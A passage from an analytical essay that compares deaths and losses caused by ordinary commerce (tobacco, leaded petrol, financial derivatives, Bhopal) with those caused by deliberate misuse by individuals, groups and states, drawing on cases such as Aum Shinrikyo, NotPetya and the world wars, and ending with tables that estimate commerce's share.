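Perrow argued that his theory applies to this case no better than to Bhopal. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he granted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but he blamed the crisis on people who knew they were imposing great risks on their firms, their clients and society. Palmer and Maher, in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010), instead thought the system's design made such a failure likely, though they also considered wrongdoing. They recommended making the system less complex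 and less tightly coupled.

The dispute matters mostly for prevention. If Perrow is right, penalties and supervision would do much to prevent another crisis, but if Palmer and Maher are right, honest and careful bankers could still cause one. AIG's case gives some support to both views. Some of its staff grew worried enough about home loans to stop insuring new securities based on them in 2006, but its senior executives did not know about the clause that ruined it. On either account, the harm was a by-product of seeking profit, so the crisis belongs to ordinary commerce.

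### Lost output and deaths

Estimates of what the crisis cost differ by trillions of dollars, even for the same country.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2013) | 6 to 14 trillion dollars, United States |
| US Government Accountability Office (2013) | From a few trillion to more than 10 trillion dollars, United States |
| Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2018) | About 70,000 dollars in lifetime income for each American |
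| Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England (2010) | 60 to 200 trillion dollars, whole world |

The San Francisco figure comes to more than 20 trillion dollars for the whole country. Estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about what would have happened without a crisis. After an ordinary recession, output returns to its earlier growth path within a few years, and the loss is the output missed in the meantime. After 2008 it did not return, so economists who expect the gap to be permanent get far larger totals than those who expect it to close. Haldane got 200 trillion dollars by treating all of the output lost in 2009 as permanent, and 60 trillion by treating a quarter of it that way. The higher figures are doubtful because some of the output on the earlier path probably depended on the housing boom and could not have lasted.

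Nobody has reliably estimated the share caused by derivatives, but even 1% of the lowest Dallas figure would be 60 billion dollars, six times the working threshold.

Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2014 that Europe, the United States and Canada had at least 10,000 more suicides between 2008 and 2010 than earlier trends predicted. In 2016, Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues linked the 2008 financial crisis to about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in the richer countries, and found that universal health care seemed to protect people. The suicide estimate is more believable because suicides rise soon after people lose their jobs, while most cancers take years to kill.

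On the other hand, total death rates often fall in recessions. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared American areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit lightly. They found that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the death rate by about 0.5%, partly because the air became cleaner. On that evidence, the crisis may have saved more American lives than it took. These figures don't apply to a country such as Greece, which cut its health budget deeply. The crisis is more safely recorded as a financial loss, with the deaths left out.

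### Rogue traders

The best-known derivatives disasters are the work of one dishonest employee. Nick Leeson traded in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank more than 200 years old. He also ran the department that checked and settled his trades, which saved the bank the cost of a second manager. He hid his losses in an unused error account and told London that he was making large profits. By January 1995 he had bet heavily that Japanese share prices would stay steady, but they fell after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January. He tried to recover the money with bigger bets, and by late February he had lost 827 million pounds, more than the bank could pay. The Bank of England chose not to rescue Barings because it saw little danger to other banks, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for one pound.

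Leeson lied to his employer and went to prison, but he was hoping for profits, and the losses worked against his plan. The sorting rule therefore places his losses under ordinary commerce too. Unlike AIG, which sold its swaps openly and with its managers' approval, he needed to hide what he was doing.

Rogue traders have also lost much less. Leeson lost about 1.3 billion dollars. Jérôme Kerviel lost 4.9 billion euros, or about 7 billion dollars, at the French bank Société Générale in 2008. This is the largest rogue trading loss on record, but it is still below the working threshold of 10 billion dollars. The year before, a trading desk at the American bank Morgan Stanley lost about 9 billion dollars on swaps tied to home loans, in trades it was authorized to make.

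## Deliberate misuse by individuals, groups and states

Nick Leeson ruined his bank while trying to make it money. An attacker who sets out to do harm is not necessarily more likely to cause it, because he gets far less help. Lead from petrol reached children through the ordinary business of refiners, garages and motorists, whereas a poisoner has to find every helper himself, and many of the people he approaches would report him.

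### The steps of an attack

Anyone who wants to kill a large number of people needs roughly six things: a lasting motive, the means (money, materials and somewhere to work), skill, organisation, a way of delivering the harm to the victims, and the ability to evade the police until the attack is finished. Plots have failed for lack of each of these.

| Step | A plan that stopped there |
|---|---|
| Motive | Germany held stocks of nerve agents in the Second World War but never used them in battle, partly for fear of retaliation |
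| Means | Al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material in the 1990s and got none |
| Skill | Two car bombs left in central London in 2007 did not explode |
| Organisation | Somebody warned a lord to stay away from Parliament in 1605, and he gave away the Gunpowder Plot |
| Delivery | Passengers overpowered a man who tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001 |
| Evasion | British police arrested a group in 2006 before they could board the airliners they meant to bomb |

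If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A group with a 50% chance of success at each of an attack's six steps has about a 1.6% chance of completing it. The hardest step matters most. If the group has a 90% chance at five steps and a 1% chance at the sixth, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and perfecting the five easier steps would raise that only to 1%.

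*Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, uses a chain like this to compare how likely different actors are to cause a biological disaster. Weak actors are much more common than powerful ones. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of success at each step and a lone attacker has 10%. Over six steps, the state succeeds 53% of the time and the lone attacker once in a million tries, so it would take more than 500,000 lone attackers to match one state. Over two steps, the chances are 81% and 1%, so 81 lone attackers would match the state. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that a powerful actor would be the more likely source of a disaster that requires many steps, but that weak actors quickly overtake it as the number of steps falls.

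Multiplying the probabilities can also underestimate attackers, because a group that fails may try again. With two tries at every step, the 1.6% becomes 18%, and with three it becomes 45%. The steps are also not independent, since a group that can pass the hardest one can probably pass the rest.

Estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism vary widely with their assumptions. In a student paper, Kwok recounts Michael Levi's argument that a group would have to complete 20 steps to set off a nuclear device. Its overall chance of success would be about 1 in 3.5 billion if it had a one in three chance at each step, and 12% if it had a nine in ten chance. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. Matthew Bunn of Harvard put the chance at 29% over a decade. He assumed that a group trying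 to buy nuclear material on the black market would succeed 20% of the time, based on two groups that had both failed.

Downes and Hobbs thought such numbers meant little. Engineers developed the method for machinery, whose parts fail at steady rates, whereas attackers change their plans. After airports installed metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and about as many people died. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, though it does not make them all equally plausible. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn wrote. If he was right, there was an even chance of no attack in that time, so the absence of one hardly counts against his estimate. It does rule out an annual chance anywhere near one in two.

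### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got further with unconventional weapons than any other private group. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine who predicted the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It spent millions of dollars on weapons. In 1990, after it ran for parliament and won hardly any votes, the cult seems to have shifted from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it.

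Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it attempted to attack the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an international airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill or noticed. One member fell into a vat of the agent and nearly drowned, but it did not make him ill. The cult tried again in 1993, first with a different agent and then with the original one, and apparently harmed no one.

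*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the source of much of what is known about these failures. It draws on the accounts of leading members, some of them on death row. The man in charge of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with the organisms he was trying to use. People gain that experience by working beside others who already have it, and a secret group cannot ask such people for help. Asahara chose the cult's projects on a whim, and its members also looked for uranium in Australia and searched an archive in Serbia for plans of an earthquake machine. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

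Aum Shinrikyo survived its setbacks partly because the police were slow. Neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. Investigators suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured.

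On 20 March 1995, with a police raid expected within days, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. About 1,000 of the injured were moderately or severely poisoned, while most of the others were frightened or only slightly affected. The attack killed far fewer than 1,000 people, but it might qualify as a catastrophe on a generous reading of "comparable injury".

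Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign that mass killing with biological weapons is much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek partly agreed. He thought several other obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the ones it met, but he also blamed bungling, which a later group might avoid. One very unusual cult is weak evidence either way. The cult's persistence is more worrying, because it kept trying through five years of failure until something worked.

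### Anthrax letters and hijacked airliners

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

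If the FBI was right, Ivins did not have to solve the problems that defeated Aum, because his employer had supplied the training, equipment and material. Swiss life scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* described the anthrax letters as the only large case of research misuse so far. The only other well-known biological attack by a private group in modern America came in 1984, when followers of an Indian guru in Oregon contaminated restaurant food before a local election, making 751 people ill but killing nobody.

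Al-Qaeda avoided the hard steps in another way, by using fuelled airliners as weapons instead of building its own. On 11 September 2001, 19 men hijacked four airliners and killed 2,977 people in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania. Several of the hijackers had learned to fly at ordinary American flight schools. The official commission that investigated the plot estimated that it cost between 400,000 and 500,000 dollars. The fourth aircraft never reached its target because its passengers had heard about the others by telephone and fought back. Insurers paid out more than 30 billion dollars. The wars that followed killed several hundred thousand people, but those deaths should be counted among the ones caused by states.

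At least two later attacks by armed groups also killed more than 1,000 people. Islamic State murdered well over 1,000 captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, and Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Both groups controlled territory and had thousands of fighters at the time, so they were more like small states than a cult. They killed mostly with guns.

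### Terrorism and homicide

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists attacks by non-state groups and individuals since 1970. Through 2017 it recorded about 410,000 deaths, including the attackers' but not those from 1993, because that year's records were lost. The deadliest year was 2014, with more than 44,000 deaths.

Deaths have fallen a long way since then. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, down 28% in a year and the lowest figure since 2007. Of these deaths, 57 were in Western countries. Pakistan overtook Burkina Faso as the worst affected country, according to the institute's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing*. The institute and the database use different definitions, so their figures do not form a single series. Neither covers violence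 by governments. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that deaths from terrorism and war have a heavy tail, so the yearly totals also depend on a few very large attacks.

Ordinary murder kills about as many people each year as the database recorded in almost half a century of terrorism. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted 458,000 intentional homicides in 2021, and the killers used guns in nearly half the cases where the method was known. The Global Burden of Disease study counted 251,000 deaths from firearms in 2016, of which 64% were homicides, 27% suicides and 9% accidents. These sources put gun homicides between 160,000 and 215,000 a year.

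A murderer with a gun needs a motive and a weapon, but very little skill, organisation or delivery. Many never try to evade the police. Homicide therefore requires only a short chain of steps, the case in which Sandberg and Nelson expected weak actors to matter most, and almost all murderers are individuals without the backing of a group.

If tobacco counts as a technological catastrophe because its deaths add up over decades, guns have to count for the same reason, even though no single murder comes near the threshold of 1,000 deaths. Murderers kill more than 400,000 people a year and have killed over ten million since 2000. Gun makers profit from the weapons, but gun homicides count as deliberate misuse because the killer's plan fails if nobody gets hurt. Many of the other homicides involve knives, ropes or bare hands, and it is debatable whether all of those deaths should count as harm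 from technology.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program spread through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. The program, later known as NotPetya, locked computers and demanded a ransom, but paying did not bring the files back. Within hours it reached companies around the world. The Danish shipping firm Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers.

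The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is 10 billion dollars, exactly the working threshold for a catastrophe. The estimate came from the White House, and a former official confirmed it to the magazine *Wired* in 2018, but nobody has published the calculation. The six best-known corporate losses are Merck (870 million dollars), FedEx (400 million), Saint-Gobain (384 million), Maersk (about 300 million), Mondelez (188 million) and Reckitt Benckiser (129 million). They add up to less than 2.3 billion. If the 10 billion figure is right, the other three-quarters would have to come from Ukraine and from companies that did not disclose their losses.

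Almost everyone who reported a figure for NotPetya's losses had a reason to prefer a particular one. Governments accusing Russia gained from a large total. Merck claimed 1.4 billion dollars from its insurers, well above the 870 million usually listed. Companies without insurance often prefer not to mention an attack. Some lost sales also return a few weeks later, when customers place delayed orders. NotPetya is best treated as a borderline case.

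Totals for cybercrime as a whole are even less reliable. The consultancy Cybersecurity Ventures projected worldwide costs of 10.5 trillion dollars for 2025 by applying a growth rate to an earlier estimate. The FBI added up the losses in the complaints it received and reached 16.6 billion dollars for 2024, most of it from fraud such as fake investments. Its figure leaves out victims who did not complain, but every dollar in it is a loss that a person or company reported. Fraud counts as deliberate misuse because the fraudster gains what the victim loses, so cybercrime passes the threshold in a single year even on the FBI's narrow count.

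### States at war

Governments have killed on another scale altogether.

| Event | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons in the First World War | About 90,000 |
| First World War, all causes | 15 to 20 million |
| Murder of Europe's Jews by Nazi Germany and its collaborators | About 6 million |
| Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to the end of 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 |
| Second World War, all causes, including the previous two rows | 60 to 85 million |

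The German army began large-scale gas warfare near Ypres in April 1915, and the other main armies soon followed. Gas injured more than a million men but caused less than 1% of the war's deaths, far fewer than artillery. In China during the 1930s and 1940s, the Japanese army deliberately spread disease, which Aum later failed to do. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

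The Holocaust depended more on administration than on invention. Officials compiled lists, passed laws that stripped Jews of their jobs and property, and scheduled trains. About 2.7 million of the victims died in killing centres such as Auschwitz and Treblinka. German forces and their collaborators shot around 2 million more, and most of the rest died of hunger, disease and abuse in ghettos and camps. Unlike private killers, the perpetrators rarely had to evade the police, because the police took part.

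The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, makes the clearest comparison with Aum.

| Step | Aum Shinrikyo | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | One leader's prophecies | A declared war and fear of a German bomb |
| Means | Millions of dollars | About 2 billion dollars |
| Skill | A few graduates, some working outside their fields | Leading physicists and the engineers of large companies |
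| Organisation | About a dozen trusted members, with helpers who often knew little | About 130,000 workers at the peak, most of whom did not know the purpose |
| Delivery | Members on foot, on trains | An air force with specially trained crews |
| Evasion | Police could have ended it on any day | The government guarded the secret by law |

Money also let the Manhattan Project keep going despite failures. Producing the bomb's fuel was the hardest step, and nobody knew which method would work, so the government paid for several at once. Few private groups could afford to do that.

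States also fail, and Germany's atomic project never came close to producing a weapon. Other states can deter them too, whereas threats could not deter Asahara, who hoped for the end of the world. But a government that decides to kill can use public money and legal authority at every step.

The wars' death tolls overstate how many deaths modern technology added. Hunger and disease killed tens of millions of people in the Second World War, especially in China and the Soviet Union, and armies were starving cities long before they had aircraft. But railways, radios and motor vehicles let armies occupy and blockade much larger areas, so counting only people killed by modern weapons would understate technology's contribution. Bombs, shells, gas and organised murder together still account for many millions of deaths by any reasonable estimate.

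### The suppliers

Commercial firms provided much of what states used. German dye manufacturers, including BASF and Bayer, made the poison gas of the First World War. DuPont, which also made the additive for leaded petrol, built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar above its costs for the Hanford work. Union Carbide, later the majority owner of the Bhopal plant's operator, ran a uranium plant for the project in Tennessee. In the 1930s the Ethyl Corporation had formed a partnership with the German chemical company IG Farben to make tetraethyl lead in Germany, where the air force needed it for aviation fuel.

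Firms supplied the Holocaust too. The engineering company Topf and Sons built ovens for Auschwitz. The German railway charged the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, a third-class fare for each person deported and half that for children under ten. IG Farben built a factory beside Auschwitz, where working conditions killed many thousands of prisoners.

The SS also bought a commercial pesticide to murder people at Auschwitz. In 1946 a British military court tried Bruno Tesch, whose company had supplied it. He argued that he had sold it to kill insects and did not know of any other use. The court decided he did know, and he and his deputy were hanged. An American tribunal was more lenient with the managers of IG Farben, convicting 13 of them and giving none more than eight years.

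Later suppliers have occasionally faced trial as well. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, killing up to 5,000 people in Halabja in March 1988. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat had sold the Iraqi government large quantities of the chemicals it needed to make the weapons. A court in The Hague sent him to prison in 2005 for complicity in war crimes.

Tesch and van Anraat were on the second rung of the ladder of intent, because they knew what would happen and wanted only the money. They would have made the same money if the customer had thrown the goods away, so under the sorting rule their sales alone would be ordinary commerce. But the buyer's plan required the deaths, and each death is counted in only one category, so these deaths count as deliberate misuse by states. Arms makers are a harder case, because an army would stop buying shells that hurt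 nobody. Deaths from shells are counted under the states that fired them, though anyone who believes that arms companies help cause wars could fairly move a share of those deaths to commerce.

### Terror or error

In biology it can be hard to tell an attack from an accident, and a well-known bet covered both. In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that one disaster caused by "bioterror or bioerror" would produce a million casualties inside six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant a disaster with the same effect as an attack but caused by carelessness. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with 400 dollars at stake for charity.

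*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, sets out their opposing views. Pinker thought any extreme kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, fewer have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease, and complicated plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world. He most feared a lone expert who thought the planet had too many people and did not care which of them died, because governments and most terrorist groups would hesitate to release something they could not control.

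Covid-19 has since killed more than 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 15 to 35 million by estimates of excess deaths. The bet excluded natural epidemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Most experts thought it had passed to people from animals. Others suspected the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses in the city where the outbreak began. When the bet fell due in January 2021, Rees and Pinker agreed to wait.

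In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker later explained in a letter to the *Spectator* that they had taken the rule from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast gave that outcome a 2% chance. The deadline passed without two such statements, so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

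Neither man thought this answered the question. Shortly before the deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus came from the laboratory, asked them both what had happened. Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put them at 60%, so he thought he had probably lost the bet, though he was about to win it. In his letter *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) wrote that a bet needs a fixed test and a date, while a scientist should keep adjusting to all the evidence. Ridley's complaint about the test is fair, since most of the 11 agencies had never offered an opinion and their silence counted in Pinker's favour.

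The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has continued. An expert panel convened by WHO reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that China had not shared the data needed to exclude a leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, formerly the leading American infectious disease official.

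Covid would not count as a deliberate attack under either answer. A leak from the Wuhan institute would be an error by a state laboratory that was not seeking profit. If the virus came from live animals on sale in a Wuhan market, the traders were seeking profit, though it would be a stretch to call the sale of live animals a technology. The bet was therefore a poor test of how dangerous malicious people are, because Rees could have won it without any being involved.

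In a laboratory accident in April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons seven years earlier, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

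A far larger accident may have happened in 1977, when a strain of influenza almost identical to one from the early 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. Flu viruses normally change a great deal in twenty years, so many scientists suspect that this one had been kept frozen and then spread through a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong. By one estimate it killed 700,000 people. If both the estimate and the suspicion are right, the accident killed more people than terrorists did between 1970 and 2017.

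Companies have had similar accidents. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease leaked from a site at Pirbright, England, shared by a government institute and a commercial vaccine maker, and infected cattle on nearby farms. In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, which can cause fever and joint pain for months. The Lanzhou infections belong to ordinary commerce because the factory was making a product for sale. Although the Sverdlovsk facility was making a weapon, the deaths there, like those at Chernobyl, resulted from the failures of a state enterprise that was not seeking profit and did not intend to harm the people who died.

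## What the tally shows and how far it can be trusted

Most of the cases so far have a death toll, but few have an agreed figure, so the table gives low and high estimates. It also has a third category for disasters at works that a state ran without seeking a profit.

| Case | Column | Period | Low | High | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Commerce (proven fraud) | 1901–2000 | 100 million | 100 million | Deaths |
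| Tobacco | Commerce (proven fraud) | 2001–2025 | 125 million | 175 million | Deaths |
| Leaded petrol | Commerce | 2001–2025 | 2 million | 44 million | Deaths |
| Leaded petrol | Commerce | Americans alive in 2015 | 824 million | No range | IQ points |
| CFCs | Commerce | 2001–2050 | Some thousands | Unsettled | Extra skin cancers |
| US opioids, lawful firms | Commerce (proven fraud) | 1999–2021 | 280,000 | 444,000 | Deaths |
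| US opioids, illegal trade | Commerce, listed apart | 1999–2021 | 201,000 | 365,000 | Deaths |
| Bhopal | Commerce | From 1984 | 3,800 | 25,000 | Deaths |
| Derivatives in the 2008 crisis | Commerce | From 2007 | 60 billion | 14 trillion | Dollars |
| Murder | Misuse, individuals | 1901–2025 | 10 million | 29 million | Deaths |
| Terrorism | Misuse, individuals and groups | 1970–2017 | 410,000 | 410,000 | Deaths |
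| First World War | Misuse, states | 1914–1918 | 15 million | 18 million | Deaths |
| Second World War | Misuse, states | 1939–1945 | 48 million | 85 million | Deaths |
| All state killing, both wars included | Misuse, states | 1901–2000 | 63 million | 200 million | Deaths |
| NotPetya | Misuse, states | 2017 | 2.3 billion | 10 billion | Dollars |
| Chernobyl | State-run works | From 1986 | 4,000 | 60,000 | Deaths |
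| Banqiao dam | State-run works | 1975 | 26,000 | 240,000 | Deaths |

Several rows depend on rough assumptions. The tobacco figures since 2001 are based on 5 to 7 million deaths a year for 25 years. For leaded petrol, the low figure is a tenth of the smallest estimate of yearly deaths from lead, and the high figure is half of the newest estimate, each multiplied by 25 years. Earlier deaths are left out because nobody has estimated them. The low figure for murder includes only gun killings. No worldwide count exists for most of the twentieth century, so both murder figures apply the 2021 rate to an average population of about 3 billion.

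The figures for the world wars come from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which collects historians' low and high estimates. The high figure for all state killing adds battle deaths to a count by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. Many historians think his total is too high. Many of the victims also starved or died of exposure, and killing people in those ways takes little technology.

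### Disasters at state-run works

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. About 30 people died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that cancer would kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. A year later two British scientists, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, put the eventual toll at 30,000 to 60,000. Their estimate included hundreds of millions of people who received tiny doses, and it assumed that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk. Nobody can check that assumption by counting cancers, because the normal variation in those populations is far larger than the predicted increase.

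The Banqiao dam in Henan, China, and some 60 other dams failed in August 1975 after a typhoon dropped more than a year's rain in a few days. About 26,000 people drowned, and hunger and disease afterwards killed perhaps 145,000 more. The government kept the toll secret for decades. The hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended twelve sluice gates for another dam in the same scheme, but officials thought him too cautious and built five. A project can therefore skimp on safety even when it has no shareholders.

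### The commercial share

The next table shows the percentage of deaths attributed to ordinary commerce. The lower end of each range uses the low figures for commerce and the high figures for all other sources, and the upper end does the reverse.

| What the total includes | 1901–2000 | 1901–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, individuals and groups | 85–94% | 89–97% |
| The same, plus killing by states | 31–59% | 50–81% |
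| The same, plus disasters at state-run works | 31–59% | 50–81% |

If states are left out, commerce has killed far more people than malicious actors, however the tally is read. Including states can reverse that result, because tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, while the two world wars alone killed between 63 and 103 million. Commerce accounts for a larger share of the deaths when the years since 2001 are included, because cigarettes have probably killed more people in those years than in the whole twentieth century, and no war since then has come near the size of the world wars.

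The result depends mostly on tobacco. Without it, commerce's share of the deaths from 1901 to 2025 could be anywhere from 9% to 81% if states are excluded, and at most 38% if they are included. Anyone who counts the cigarette companies as malicious actors because of their proven fraud would therefore get a very different answer.

Disasters at state-run works barely change the totals, but they greatly affect the shares for sudden failures. The lowest estimate of the death toll at Banqiao is higher than the highest for Bhopal. Commerce accounts for between 1% and 45% of the combined deaths from Bhopal, Chernobyl and Banqiao. A much larger state disaster, the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, killed between 15 and 55 million people. The table omits it because impossible grain quotas caused it more than any machine did. Including it would lower the bottom of the twentieth-century range from 31%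 to 27%.

### Earlier tallies

Most other tallies of such harms found that commerce did a great deal of damage, partly because of what they set out to count. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 case studies of hazards from economic activity, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. Specialists dated the early warnings and described how governments and firms responded. A second volume (2013) added leaded petrol, the mercury poisoning at Minamata and other cases, and attributed most of the historical harms to irresponsible corporations. Its editors chose the topics with the help of an advisory board and two scientific bodies, but they were not looking for attacks, so the list can't show whether attackers or companies do more harm.

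The agency also knew that it had mostly picked warnings that came true. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

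Only four cases passed:

- the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- the sweetener saccharin
- food irradiation
- a fungus that attacked maize

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the science was unsettled for another third. Most of the rest were either alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, or cases where regulators had dealt with one risk and encountered another.

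Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled many uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The objection has some force, but even if every unsettled case were a false alarm, the total would be only about 33 of the 88. The greater problem is that the 88 came mostly from a few authors who were looking for bad regulation. These cases are not a random sample of regulations, nor are the agency's cases a random sample of products, so dividing one count by the other would not show how often precaution is wasted.

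Public health researchers have used a different method, adding up the deaths from products that companies sell, based on Global Burden of Disease estimates. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023) attributed 19 million deaths a year, or 34% of all deaths in the world, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. Harmful commercial practices added 1.2 million. The figures leave out lead and prescribed opioids, so the true number could be higher.

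They also gave an alternative total of 33 million, which is less convincing. It adds 9 million deaths from tobacco, 11 million from poor diet, more than 10 million from fossil-fuel pollution and 3 million from alcohol. The death of a smoker with a bad diet in a polluted city can be counted in three of those figures. Much of the harm from poor diet also comes from eating too little fruit and wholegrain, rather than from a harmful product that someone sold.

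The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Commercial determinants of noncommunicable diseases in the WHO European Region* used the same kind of data for its region and found 2.7 million deaths a year, or 24.5% of all deaths there. According to the Guardian's *More than 2.5m estimated deaths a year in Europe* (2024), tobacco caused 1,151,575 of them, fossil fuels 578,908, alcohol 426,857 and hazards at work 174,732, with salt, processed meat, sugary drinks and trans fats making up the rest. These figures are precise but quite uncertain. Another WHO estimate attributes 8.8% of the region's deaths to alcohol, which would be about 970,000 rather than 427,000.

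Neither health tally includes deaths caused by attackers. If commerce kills 19 million people a year, murderers about 458,000 and terrorists fewer than 6,000, then commerce accounts for about 98% of these deaths, excluding killings by states.

The American philosopher Jeffrey Reiman (1990), in *Rich Get Richer and the Poor Get Prison*, argued that the criminal justice system ignores many acts that are as dangerous as crimes. He compared estimates of deaths from workplace disease and injury, pollution and bad medical care with police counts of murder. For the comparison with deaths at work, he halved the murders because only about half of Americans were in the workforce. Truthout's *Unequal responsibility for crime* gives similar later figures from the newsletter *Corporate Crime Reporter*: about 19,000 murders in 1998 and 56,000 deaths from work-related disease. On those numbers, commerce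 accounts for 75% of the combined deaths, or 85% if the murders are halved. However, the disease figure is an estimate, while the murder figure is a count.

### Biases in the record

Leaded petrol, Bhopal and OxyContin are in the record because they went badly. The American government's inventory of industrial chemicals has more than 80,000 entries, and only a small fraction of them are notorious, so a list of disasters makes the next new product look more dangerous than it probably is. The list also makes commerce's death toll too small, because it leaves out familiar causes of death such as alcohol and coal smoke, which get fewer histories than scandals do. Some attackers' plots are missing too, but most of them came to nothing and would add few deaths.

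Commerce is also much larger than crime, and most of what it does is useful. WHO counted 1.19 million road deaths in 2021. Not all of the driving was for work, but firms sold nearly all the vehicles for profit, so the deaths could fairly be counted as commercial, which would add about 30 million to the commercial total since 2001. The same cars and lorries take people to hospital and food to shops. In the United States, road deaths rose from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 41,000 in 2023, but Americans drove roughly 60 times as far, so deaths per 100 million miles fell from 24 to about 1.3.

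At that rate, a ten-mile drive has about a one in 8 million chance of killing somebody. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people in less than two miles. His journey was nearly 700 million times as deadly as an ordinary ten-mile drive. Ordinary driving still kills far more people every year than such attacks do, because there is so much more of it. Commerce's share of the harm is therefore larger because there is so much commerce, and that share is a poor guide to how much harm one more seller or one more attacker would do. It also leaves out benefits, which are large for lorries and few, if any, for cigarettes.

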